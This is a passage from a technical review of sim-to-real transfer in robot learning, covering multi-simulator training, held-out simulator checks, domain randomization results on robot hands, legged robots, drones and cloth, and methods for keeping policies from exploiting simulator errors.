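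*∇Mimic* (2026) traced one such gap to a single setting. A humanoid policy that scored 0.87 in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, scored 0.75 in another simulator, NablaEngine. The policy had trained without collisions between the robot's own body parts, and switching these collisions on in MuJoCo Warp also lowered its score to 0.75. When both simulators used the same robot model and settings, the fully trained *∇Mimic* policies' scores differed by at most 0.001 between the two.

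If settings cause most of the difference between simulators, engineers could get much the same benefit by varying those settings in one simulator. But they would first have to know which settings matter. Training on several simulators varies those settings without anyone having to identify them.

### PolySim's theorem

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any single one. Let $T_0$ be the real world's probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action, and let $T_i$ be those of simulator $i$. The proof measures the simulator's error by

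$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\,T_i(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance by which one would have to move the predicted outcomes to make them match the real ones. The supremum picks out the state and action with the largest error. A lemma then bounds the reality gap, which here means the largest gap for any policy under consideration:

$$G_i \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_V\,\Delta_i$$

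where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L_V$ limits how fast the expected return can change from one state to a nearby one. The proof represents PolySim by the mixture $T_Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. It assumes that the best mixture has a smaller error than every single simulator and concludes that its reality gap is smaller too.

The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose one engine predicts that a robot's foot will land 2 millimeters ahead of where it really lands, and another predicts 2 millimeters behind. The mixture in the theorem picks one of the two engines at random, so it is wrong by 2 millimeters every time, even though the average of the two predictions is exactly right. In general, if the engines and the real robot are deterministic, the mixture's error in any one situation is the weighted average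 of the engines' errors, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

A mixture of engines can have a smaller worst error than either engine alone if they fail in different situations. Suppose one engine is off by 1 millimeter on hard floors and 10 on soft ones, and the other has the reverse errors. An even mixture is off by 5.5 millimeters on both floors, compared with a worst error of 10 for each engine. If both engines are worst on soft floors, mixing them can't bring the worst error below that of the better engine. Finding the weights of a good mixture also requires knowing how the real world behaves.

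The step from errors to gaps is also weak because the lemma gives only upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller gap. To address this, the proof includes the claim that some policies come arbitrarily close to the bound for the best single simulator, but it doesn't include a derivation of this for the policies a robot might use.

The theorem describes a world that may switch engines at every step, whereas in PolySim each simulated robot stays in one simulator. If the program picked one of three engines at random at each step, an exploit that needs ten consecutive steps in the same faulty engine would work only once in about 59,000 tries. If a whole episode runs in one engine, the exploit works in a third of all episodes, and a policy with memory can learn to recognize those episodes.

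### Blending engines

*PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out a related limit of PolySim. If none of the engines models a contact correctly, switching among them still gives a wrong motion each time. *PaletteSim* instead uses a neural network trained to imitate four engines: MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Two extra inputs set which engine's contact behavior the network imitates, and intermediate values produce a blend. In the landing example, a blend could predict the point halfway between the two engines' predictions, which random switching never does.

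Son and colleagues fitted the blend and the physical parameters to recordings of a real G1 walking and of a box tossed onto the ground. On recordings not used in the fit, the best blend had 20.4% less prediction error for walking and 8.1% less for the box than the best single-engine setting of the same network.

They then trained a walking policy with a randomly drawn blend in each episode and compared it with a policy trained in MuJoCo Warp on the real G1. Both policies used the same reward and the same randomization of physical parameters. Over 16 walking tests, the policy trained on blends strayed 25.9% less from the commanded path. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring on a real robot what varying the contact rules adds to varying the parameters. But the simulators also differ in other ways, since one is a neural network and the other solves the equations of motion.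 Training another policy in the same network, with the blend fixed to one engine, would have separated these effects. Blending also can't supply what all four engines lack, such as the bending of the robot's body or the slack in its gears.

### A second engine as a held-out check

A less demanding option is to train in one engine and use another only for testing. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved a kick for the small humanoid robot Nao in the V-REP simulator. The kick had to work in another simulator, Webots, before Eaton tried it on the robot, where it worked reasonably well. Eaton used this check to catch behavior that exploited a weakness of either simulator and to avoid damaging the robot. Humanoid-Gym, a training package released in 2024, similarly lets users train in Isaac Gym and test in MuJoCo.

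In *Around the World* (2026), a project on a 270-gram four-legged robot, replaying the same policy across physics engines exposed a serious problem before anyone ran the policy on the robot. The robot's lower leg segments weigh only about 1 gram each, so small errors in force move them a lot. Isaac Gym held each motor torque constant through several rounds of contact calculations, while MuJoCo used shorter steps, and torque control failed badly in Isaac Gym. The team then switched the training simulator to motors that receive target positions instead of torques.

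A policy that fails a check isn't always bad. In *SKooP* (2026), policies trained in Isaac Gym failed in MuJoCo when the rotating parts of the motors had zero inertia, which is Isaac Gym's default. With a small positive inertia, none of the reported tests in MuJoCo failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately. *UniLab* (2026) uses a test that helps interpret such results. It trains one policy in each of two simulators and runs both policies in both. If a policy scores poorly in the other simulator but the policy trained there does well, the difficulty of that simulator alone doesn't explain the poor score.

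Passing a test in a second simulator can also be weak evidence that a policy doesn't exploit simulator errors. *ComplexMimic* (2026) trained policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in Isaac Lab, where its method succeeded in 77% of attempts and the best competing method in 61%. Both simulators normally use PhysX, so the test could miss an exploit of PhysX's contact rule. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a policy for grasping mugs from PhysX to a different engine, Newton. In the Newton test, a standard routine took over the lifting once the fingers had made contact, so the test covered the approach and first touch but not whether the policy could hold the mug.

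A held-out simulator loses its value as a test once engineers train in it. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) learned behaviors in IsaacLab and used MuJoCo, which it had checked against the real robot, for validation. It then trained the final policy in MuJoCo to reproduce those behaviors. This may well have improved the policy, but MuJoCo could no longer provide independent evidence about it. Engineers with three engines must likewise choose between training on all three and keeping one for testing.

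How well a second simulator predicts real performance may depend on which simulator is used for training. Buitenweg's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* found that models trained in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, could be tested in a simpler one to estimate their performance on a small real car. The estimates weren't reliable enough to replace real tests. Training in the simpler simulator and testing in CARLA worked much less well.

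### Digital siblings

In *Two is better than one*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2024) combined two simulators' results on self-driving car software instead of using one simulator to check the other. They call the pair, Udacity and BeamNG, "digital siblings". Both are general-purpose driving simulators, whereas a digital twin is a detailed copy of one particular vehicle and can take up to five years to build.

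Biagiola and colleagues tested three neural networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane. For each of the two simulators, a search program generated winding roads likely to make the car fail. The researchers then ran every road in both simulators, grouped similar roads together and estimated how often the car failed in each group. They reported a failure only where both simulators agreed. On several hundred roads, the two simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car better than either did alone. The twin is itself a simulator, so this result doesn't measure how well the two simulators predict failures of the real car.

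Counting a failure only when two simulators both report it reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator catches 90% of real failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe roads, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to report a failure lowers the false alarm rate to 4% of safe roads, but catches only 81% of real failures.

For detecting exploits, it is better to count a failure in either simulator as a failure. A policy that exploits an error in one simulator will succeed there and may fail in the other. The siblings' rule treats this disagreement as no failure, so the exploit passes. Boeing's rule, which gave a gait zero if its run ended early in any engine, would reject it.

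## How well do randomized policies work on real robots?

Robots controlled by policies trained with domain randomization have turned cubes in their hands, walked as humanoids and raced as drones against a champion pilot, all without further training on the robot. The contribution of randomization varies by task. It was large for robot hands, whose many contacts are hard to simulate. One four-legged robot walked without randomization. On the harder cloth tasks, even policies trained with it fail more than half the time.

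### A block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that moves its joints by pulling on tendons. They gave the policy a target orientation for the block, then a new target each time the block reached the current one. A trial's score was the number of targets reached in a row. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

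The simulator, built on MuJoCo, had known structural errors. It applied torque directly to the joints instead of pulling tendons, and it treated soft surfaces as rigid. In each episode the program varied the masses of the block and the hand by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and the block's size by up to 5%. The team also added effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delays, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block. They did not give the policy readings from the hand's touch sensors, because those readings shift with air pressure and temperature in ways that are hard to simulate.

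To find out which variations mattered, the team trained five policies and ran each one ten times on the same hand. They alternated between policies so that wear on the hand would not favor any of them.

| Training | Mean score | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
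| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Leaving out either the varied parameters or the added effects removed most of the benefit. Leaving out sensor noise made no clear difference, probably because the motion-capture system tracked the block very precisely. When the policy relied on camera images instead, leaving out the noise lowered the mean from 15.2 to 5.9. The larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance variation between trials. But each row depends on a single trained policy, and a second training run might have scored differently.

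The policy trained without randomization learned the task after about 3 years of simulated experience, while the one trained with full randomization needed about 100 years to do equally well. On the real hand, the unrandomized policy usually failed before reaching a single target. The experiment doesn't show whether that policy exploited simulator errors or merely depended on exact masses and timing, since either would make it fail this way.

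Even the fully randomized policy did less than half as well on the real hand, dropping from a mean of 43.4 successful rotations in a row in simulation to 18.8. With an eight-sided prism, the mean fell from 29.0 to 7.8. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this was because they hadn't varied the parameters that govern rolling, or because rolling objects are more sensitive to details such as the hand's screw holes. The simulated hand had no screw holes, so training on the set of simulators could not have prepared the policy for them.

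### Automatic randomization and the Rubik's Cube

The ranges for the block came from months of manual tuning. A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot, so all the simulators are identical at first.
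2. The program picks one parameter and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their ranges.
3. The policy runs in this simulator, and the program stores its score in a list for that end of the range.
4. When the list is long enough, the program averages it. A high average moves that end of the range outward by a fixed step, a low average moves it inward, and the program clears the list.
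5. Between these tests, the program trains the policy on simulators with every parameter drawn at random from its current range.

Each randomization range grows only as far as the policy can handle. By the end of training on the block, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared and the block's mass from 23 to 179 grams. Gravity in a laboratory doesn't vary that much, so the ranges reflect the policy's ability rather than the engineers' uncertainty about the robot. The method varies only the parameters that people have listed for it.

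Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by the average logarithm of their individual widths:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the ends of the range for parameter $i$. Doubling every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by about 0.69. The team tested policies with several range widths on the block task, running ten trials of each policy on the real hand.

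| Training ranges | Width $\mathcal{H}$ | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, long run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

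The policy with hand-chosen ranges trained for 13.8 days, with the same settings and computing power as the automatic run of that length. The two differed only in their simulators. They scored about the same in simulation tests that used the hand-chosen ranges, but the automatic policy scored five times as high on the real hand.

The rest of the table is weaker evidence for wide ranges, because the ranges widened as training went on. The two longest runs also used more computing power. In a separate simulated experiment, policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the widest ranges slowed them most. Part of the advantage of automatic randomization therefore comes from starting with easy simulators.

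For the Rubik's Cube, a standard program worked out the moves, and the policy carried them out by flipping the cube and turning its top face. The hardest test required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 successful steps in a row. To save labor, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes the same skill as solving it. They counted a trial as half complete after 22 steps.

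| Training ranges | Mean steps | Half of the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In all rows but the last, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. Each row covers only ten trials. The 20% for a full scramble means two successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Almost all scrambles need fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the success rate on a typical scramble would be higher than on this test.

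The best policy used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The team also improved the simulator, the algorithm and the network during that time, so the gain over the two-week policies doesn't measure the effect of randomization alone. They also tested the hand with a rubber glove on, with some fingers tied together, and while poking the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each condition, but the team did not record success rates for these tests.

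Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the simulator's settings from the policy's memory alone. At the start of an episode, its predictions were little better than chance. Later, it predicted correctly in more than 80% of cases whether the cube was larger than average, but for mass it was right only 50–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Gaining such information during an episode is the implicit system identification described earlier, and a policy would need the same ability to use an exploit selectively.

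### Robot hands since 2019

Both OpenAI projects have ended, but their methods remain in use. In 2023, Handa and colleagues' DeXtreme applied automatic randomization to a different robot hand, the Allegro, and He and Xu count it among the dexterous policies that have run on real hardware. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses DeXtreme's cube task to test a new way of exploring hand movements. After two billion simulated frames, its policies averaged 12.3 consecutive targets in simulators with a fixed amount of randomization. This test compares training methods and doesn't measure transfer to a real hand.

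Recent work also tries to control several kinds of hand with one policy. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), randomizing motor settings and object size raised a policy's score from 80.1 to 85.7 on a Shadow hand it had never trained on. The gain is modest, and it applies to transfer between hands, not from simulator to robot.

Touch remains a weak point, although He and Xu report that policies combining it with vision can now handle delicate two-handed tasks and rotate objects of different shapes in the hand. They expect randomization alone to transfer touch less reliably than vision because simulators model contact poorly, but no controlled study has tested this. They judge that the transfer of touch from simulation is roughly where vision was in 2018.

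### A four-legged robot that did without randomization

The best-known counterexample comes from walking robots. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics. The policies learned to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, and to pace, moving both legs on one side together. Both gaits worked on the real robot without further training. An earlier project with the Laikago had failed to transfer the same kind of gaits directly.

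Xie and colleagues then increased each of several disturbances until the robot could no longer balance for ten seconds. The simulated figures below are averages over three policies per gait. To avoid damaging the robot, the team tested only one policy per gait on hardware.

| Largest disturbance tolerated | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
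| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

The robot could do without randomization because the simulator's errors were much smaller than the policies could tolerate. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically accurate to within 5%, and the real delay is usually below 4 milliseconds. A delay as long as the Minitaur's, 15 to 19 milliseconds, would have been about the most the Laikago's policies could handle. Ordinary training can thus be enough when the simulator is accurate and the task leaves room for error. Xie and colleagues warn that the results may differ for faster movements such as gallops and jumps.

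The table also shows that a policy can transfer successfully and still have a reality gap. The pacing robot carried less than half the load that the simulator predicted, and both gaits failed on much gentler uphill slopes than in simulation. Testing only on flat ground with no load would not have revealed these differences.

Two design choices made the policies tolerant. The motors corrected errors in joint angle gently, with less than a fifth of the stiffness used in the earlier project, and the policy received an estimate of the body's speed. Xie and colleagues found that without these choices, randomization alone could not make the policies transfer. They also found that varying the parameters that caused trouble helped, while varying unimportant ones made policies more cautious with little gain in robustness. They advise looking for a specific need in tests between simulators and randomizing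 only what matters.

"Without randomization" here means that the physics stayed fixed during training. The program still added random variation, typically about 5 degrees, to the joint angles that the policy requested, so the robot practiced recovering from many small disturbances.

### Humanoids

Most recent humanoid projects use domain randomization. He and Xu describe a policy, trained only in randomized simulators, that controlled the humanoid Digit as it walked outdoors in 2024. The policy used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt to disturbances based on its recent sensor readings and actions. Other systems let a person control a full-sized humanoid by moving their body in front of a camera.

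Some projects now vary the robot itself. In a 2025 study that He and Xu cite, researchers trained a walking policy on about a thousand simulated bodies with different shapes and joints. Performance on unfamiliar bodies improved as the number of training bodies grew. The policy then ran on two real robots it had not trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

Engineers can also let a language model choose the randomization ranges. DrEureka, a 2024 system, asks one to write both the ranges and the reward. Its choices matched those of human designers, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. He and Xu note that it's unclear whether this approach would be acceptable where safety is at stake.

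These demonstrations show that randomized policies can walk on real humanoids, but they seldom show how an unrandomized policy would have done on the same robot. The humanoid comparisons described earlier are better evidence of the effect of variety, since they compared randomization ranges of different widths, and one contact rule with a blend of several.

### Racing drones

Racing drones have little room for error, but they rarely touch anything, so their simulators can avoid the hard problem of modeling contact. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced 220-gram quadrotors at up to 22 meters per second around a 75-meter indoor track with seven gates. Their opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. The policy learned in simulation and flew the real drones without further training.

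The ranges were much narrower than for the robot hand. Thrust, drag and inertia varied by 10% in either direction and mass by 5%, with a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds. Real drones of this type differ in mass by about 3 grams, or 1.4%, so the 5% range covers this difference. The simulator was also more accurate, because its thrust model included corrections learned from data.

| Race | Policy flights | Policy's average completion | Human's average completion |
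|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Two policy-flown drones | 6 | 100% | – |
| Three policy-flown drones | 9 | 100% | – |
| Four policy-flown drones | 12 | 90.9% | – |
| One drone against the human | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three drones against the human | 12 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Completion is the average share of a three-lap race that a pilot flew before crashing, so 91.7% doesn't mean that 91.7% of the drones finished. In solo flights, the policy's best time was 16.07 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.11. The number of races was small. The twelve flights with four policy-flown drones came from just three races, and one collision can end two flights. By the formula for held-out tests, thirteen solo flights without a crash give 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 21%.

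The results show that a policy trained with modest randomization can fly at the limit of the hardware, but Geles and colleagues report no flights without randomization, so it's unclear how much it contributed. A system of 42 motion-capture cameras also gave the policy every drone's position, which removed most of the difficulty of sensing.

Geles and colleagues did measure the benefit of another kind of variety, in the behavior of other drones. In simulated races, four copies of a policy trained alone had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate because they all took the same line. Four policies trained together learned to avoid each other almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, average completion dropped to about 60%. Their ability to avoid collisions had depended on how their particular training partners flew, much as an exploit depends on the errors of a particular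 simulator.

The final policy trained against its own earlier versions and a fixed pool of 20 other policies. With four drones, it completed about 90% of the race on average, and it also did better than the alternatives when racing more drones than it had trained with. In 64,000 simulated races, its average lap took 4.96 seconds, only slightly longer than the 4.93 seconds for policies trained alone.

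### Cloth

Cloth is harder to simulate than a block or a drone. It can fold in countless ways, much of it is hidden from view, and its stiffness and friction are hard to measure. In 2018, Matas and colleagues used randomized images and physics to train policies for a robot arm, then ran them on real cloth without further training. According to He and Xu, the arm succeeded in about 90% of attempts at the easiest task, but only about 40% at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up. They conclude that sight and rough movements transferred, but the behavior of the material did not.

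Later projects did better by transferring something other than a policy trained by trial and error in randomized physics:

- Seita and colleagues (2020) had a simulated expert, with full knowledge of the cloth's position, demonstrate how to pull its corners. A network learned to imitate the expert from randomized images. Over 180 real trials, the versions that used both color and depth images spread the cloth over 83–95% of the target area.
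- Ganapathi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to match points on one view of a cloth with the same points on another. Two real robots used it to complete ten tasks with an average success rate of 80.3%.
- Ha and Song (2022) taught a robot to fling cloth open. After further training on the real robot, it did more than four times as well as a method with slow movements.

He and Xu think that changing what gets transferred narrowed the gap most and increasing the randomization narrowed it least. They also warn that the numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the projects used different tasks and measures. None of the three successes shows that wider randomization would have solved the original folding and hanging tasks.

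### How strong is the evidence?

He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. Some claims are about transfer from simulation to robots, and others are about transfer from humans, internet data, other tasks or other robots. For each claim, they asked whether the experiment compared conditions that differed only in what was transferred. They then asked whether the paper gave the number of trials or training runs along with a measure of how much the results varied.

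| Claims | Number graded | Isolated what was transferred | Also reported variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 185 | 78.4% | 8.1% |
| Simulation to reality | 43 | 79.1% | 7.0% |

Most claims are therefore based on a fair comparison, but few papers report how much the result might change if someone repeated the experiment. The percentages describe a selected set of papers, not the whole field, and one person did most of the grading. The grades don't measure the size or practical importance of an effect, so a well-controlled study in simulation can get a higher grade than a more useful one on a real robot.

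He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. They counted a replication only if a group that shared no authors with the original paper repeated the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so tests on a new robot or a new task didn't count. They searched only their own collection up to July 2026, so some replications may exist elsewhere.

The second OpenAI project shows why replication matters. Before testing automatic randomization, Akkaya and colleagues reran the policy that had averaged 18.8 targets in 2018, and it averaged only 4.0. They presume the score fell because they had modified both the hand and the simulator over the intervening year. In the original experiment, leaving out all variation in the physical parameters, one of the two most important parts of the method, had caused a similar drop, to 3.5.

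### Tuning on the real robot

Many successes count as zero-shot transfer because the policy's weights did not change after training in simulation. But engineers often change the simulators after watching a policy fail on the robot. The last step of Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe is to test the policy in the real world, adjust the simulation's parameters and train again. Real data therefore influence the next policy through the engineers' choices, even though the training program receives none.

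Akkaya and colleagues write that OpenAI's 2018 block policy needed a lot of manual tuning, in which the team repeatedly revised the randomization and tested it on the robot. When they trained a new policy on the same ranges a year later, without retuning them to the changed hardware, it averaged only 2.7 targets. The ranges had evidently suited that particular hand in its earlier condition. Automatic randomization needed far less of this tuning, although the team kept changing its simulator during the months of training.

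Tuning also inflates the reported success rate if the paper reports the same trials that were used to select the policy. Suppose a team tries ten sets of ranges, each producing a policy with a true success rate of 50%. If the team runs ten trials with each policy and reports the best result, that result will be 74% on average, even though all the policies are equally good. As with held-out simulators, the remedy is to run new trials with the chosen policy and report only those.

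Hardware tuning matters especially when judging randomization as a defense against exploits. If a policy exploits a simulator error and fails on the robot, an engineer can find the error and correct or randomize it before the next round of training. The final policy's success then reflects both randomization and repeated tests on the robot. Few papers report how many rounds they needed, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

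### Missing failures

Failed transfers are also less likely to be published. A team whose policy fails will usually keep working on it until it works, or drop the project. The published failures are mostly baselines in papers about a method that worked, such as the unrandomized policies for the block and for Peng and colleagues' puck. OpenAI's 2018 paper covers its poor results with the sphere in a single sentence. He and Xu call for researchers to record failed transfers alongside successes, because nobody can learn to predict harmful training data from successes alone.

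This selection makes overall success rates look better than a new team should expect. It distorts comparisons within one paper less, because both policies ran on the same robot, but researchers still have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Such tuning can make a large difference. On the Laikago, an unrandomized policy that looked hopeless as a baseline in one project walked in another, after a different team had changed the motor stiffness and the sensor inputs.

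## Which errors does randomization leave in place, and what removes them?

Randomization leaves in place any error that its designers didn't think to vary. For walking robots, many of these errors have been in the simulated motors, and two projects found that randomization could not make up for a bad motor model. Engineers have dealt with such errors by correcting the simulator or by changing the training so that the optimizer gains nothing from them.

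### Motor models

Tan and colleagues tested directly whether random disturbances could make up for a poor simulator. They trained policies to trot on the Minitaur under three conditions:

- the original version of Bullet, with no delay and idealized motors
- the same simulator, with a random force of 130 to 220 newtons pushing the robot's body every 1.2 seconds
- an improved simulator with the delay, a new motor model and the same pushes

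The team trained 100 policies under each condition, picked the three with the highest simulated return, and ran each of those three times on the real robot. This selection made the test hard, because it favors policies that suit the simulator's errors. All the selected policies did well in simulation. On the robot, those from the original simulator did poorly with or without the random pushes, while those from the improved simulator earned about as much as they had in simulation. The team also found that random pushes and randomized parameters had similar effects.

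Bullet's motor rule computes the force that will satisfy a condition on the joint's angle and speed at the end of the time step. A simulated motor therefore stays stable even when it corrects errors very strongly. A real motor reacts to the angle and speed it has just measured, so it can overshoot and oscillate. Varying motor strength in the original simulator would have changed how much force the motors could produce, but not this rule.

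The team replaced the rule with the standard equations for an ideal electric motor. The real robot still sank or failed to lift its feet, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. After the team added this saturation, a simulated motor followed the same path as a real one. Policies failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the new motor model or the delay.

Tan and colleagues also gave the policy fewer inputs. Policies that received only the body's tilt and rotation scored lower in simulation but higher on the robot than policies that also received the eight motor angles. With the smaller set of inputs and randomization, all nine real runs covered more than three meters without a fall. Removing an input keeps a policy from relying on simulated details of that input, but it also removes information that might have been useful.

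The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to describe with equations. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a spring in the drive of each of its twelve joints. An earlier model of such a drive had nearly a hundred parameters. The team replaced the equations with a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, each measured now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds.

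The team collected data by making the robot move its feet in waves of varying height and frequency while they disturbed it by hand. Because the twelve drives are identical, less than four minutes of movement gave more than a million samples. On recordings held back from training, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.74 newton-meters on average. Predictions that assumed an ideal motor, which delivers any requested torque at once, were off by 3.55 newton-meters.

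A policy trained with the learned motor model ran at 1.5 meters per second on the real robot, close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation and 25% above ANYmal's previous record. For walking, the team also trained one policy with an ideal motor model and another with a hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the robot without falling. Training was otherwise the same and included 30 versions of the robot with randomly varied masses, centers of mass and joint positions, but this variation did not compensate for the errors in the motor models.

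Engineers are still improving motor models. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), for example, uses a refined one for fast running.

### Controllers that depend on the noise

Randomization can also introduce an error that a controller then exploits. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey described experiments with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across. They measured the random variation in its sensors and motors, then evolved neural networks in a simulator with no noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount. One task was to avoid obstacles, and the other was to approach a lamp. For each task and noise level, they ran evolution five times, copied the resulting networks to the real robot, and scored out of 10 how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

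| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and each covers only five networks, but individual failures show what went wrong. In simulation without noise, one network circled the room endlessly by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and the network was blind on one side, so the robot hit things.

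With double noise, another network approached the lamp almost perfectly in simulation but was useless on the real robot. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, too weakly to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator, the excess noise sometimes pushed both signals up together, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and occasionally backed away into the rear wall.

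Noise can also have the wrong form. The usual method draws a separate random error for each sensor, but Meeden (1998) found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* that some groups of sensors respond together. Controllers evolved with partly correlated noise transferred better.

### Making false features unreliable

The double-noise network could rely on the excess noise because it was present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, drew from this a rule for building simulators:

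1. The engineer lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and models them.
2. Every other feature of the simulator has no basis in reality, although the program needs some value for it. The engineer varies these features so much from trial to trial that no controller can succeed consistently by relying on them.
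3. The modeled interactions also vary from trial to trial, by roughly as much as the model may be wrong.

Ordinary domain randomization mostly follows the last step. The second step differs because it varies features that the engineer knows to be false, and does so without regard to what is plausible.

Jakobi tested the rule on a task that the simulator only partly represented. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator had no junction, so when the simulated robot reached the end of one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. In some trials the sensors facing the false wall returned their maximum value, and in others they returned low or random values. A controller that succeeded in every trial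 had to ignore those readings.

The simulator took about 300 lines of code. On the real robot, the evolved network made the correct turn in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in training. By the formula for held-out tests, its failure rate was below about 5% with 95% confidence, although this applies only to one network in a simple maze.

An engineer who applied the rule to Habitat would have made the robot slide along walls in some episodes and stop when it hit them in others. Cutting corners would then have failed often enough to be a poor strategy, although a policy with memory could still have done it in the episodes that allowed sliding.

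According to Jakobi, identifying the false features is the most difficult part, because most are side effects of the modeling. Too much variation can also prevent evolution from finding a controller that succeeds reliably.

### Discarding experience that uses a known fault

Engineers who know what an exploit looks like can detect it and withhold the reward. This works even if every simulator in the training set has the same error. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, did this for a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes with about half a millimeter of clearance. Fast physics engines let solid parts overlap, which policies can exploit much as Cheney's soft robots did. The training program checks for overlap as follows:

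1. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the simulated peg.
2. For each point that lies inside the solid material of the socket, it computes the distance to the socket's surface. The largest distance, $d$, is the depth of the overlap.
3. If $d$ exceeds 1 millimeter, the program leaves the episode's return out of the policy update.
4. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon_d)$$

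The constant $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the weight falls as overlap increases. An episode keeps its full return if there is no overlap, and 24% of it if the overlap is $\epsilon_d$.

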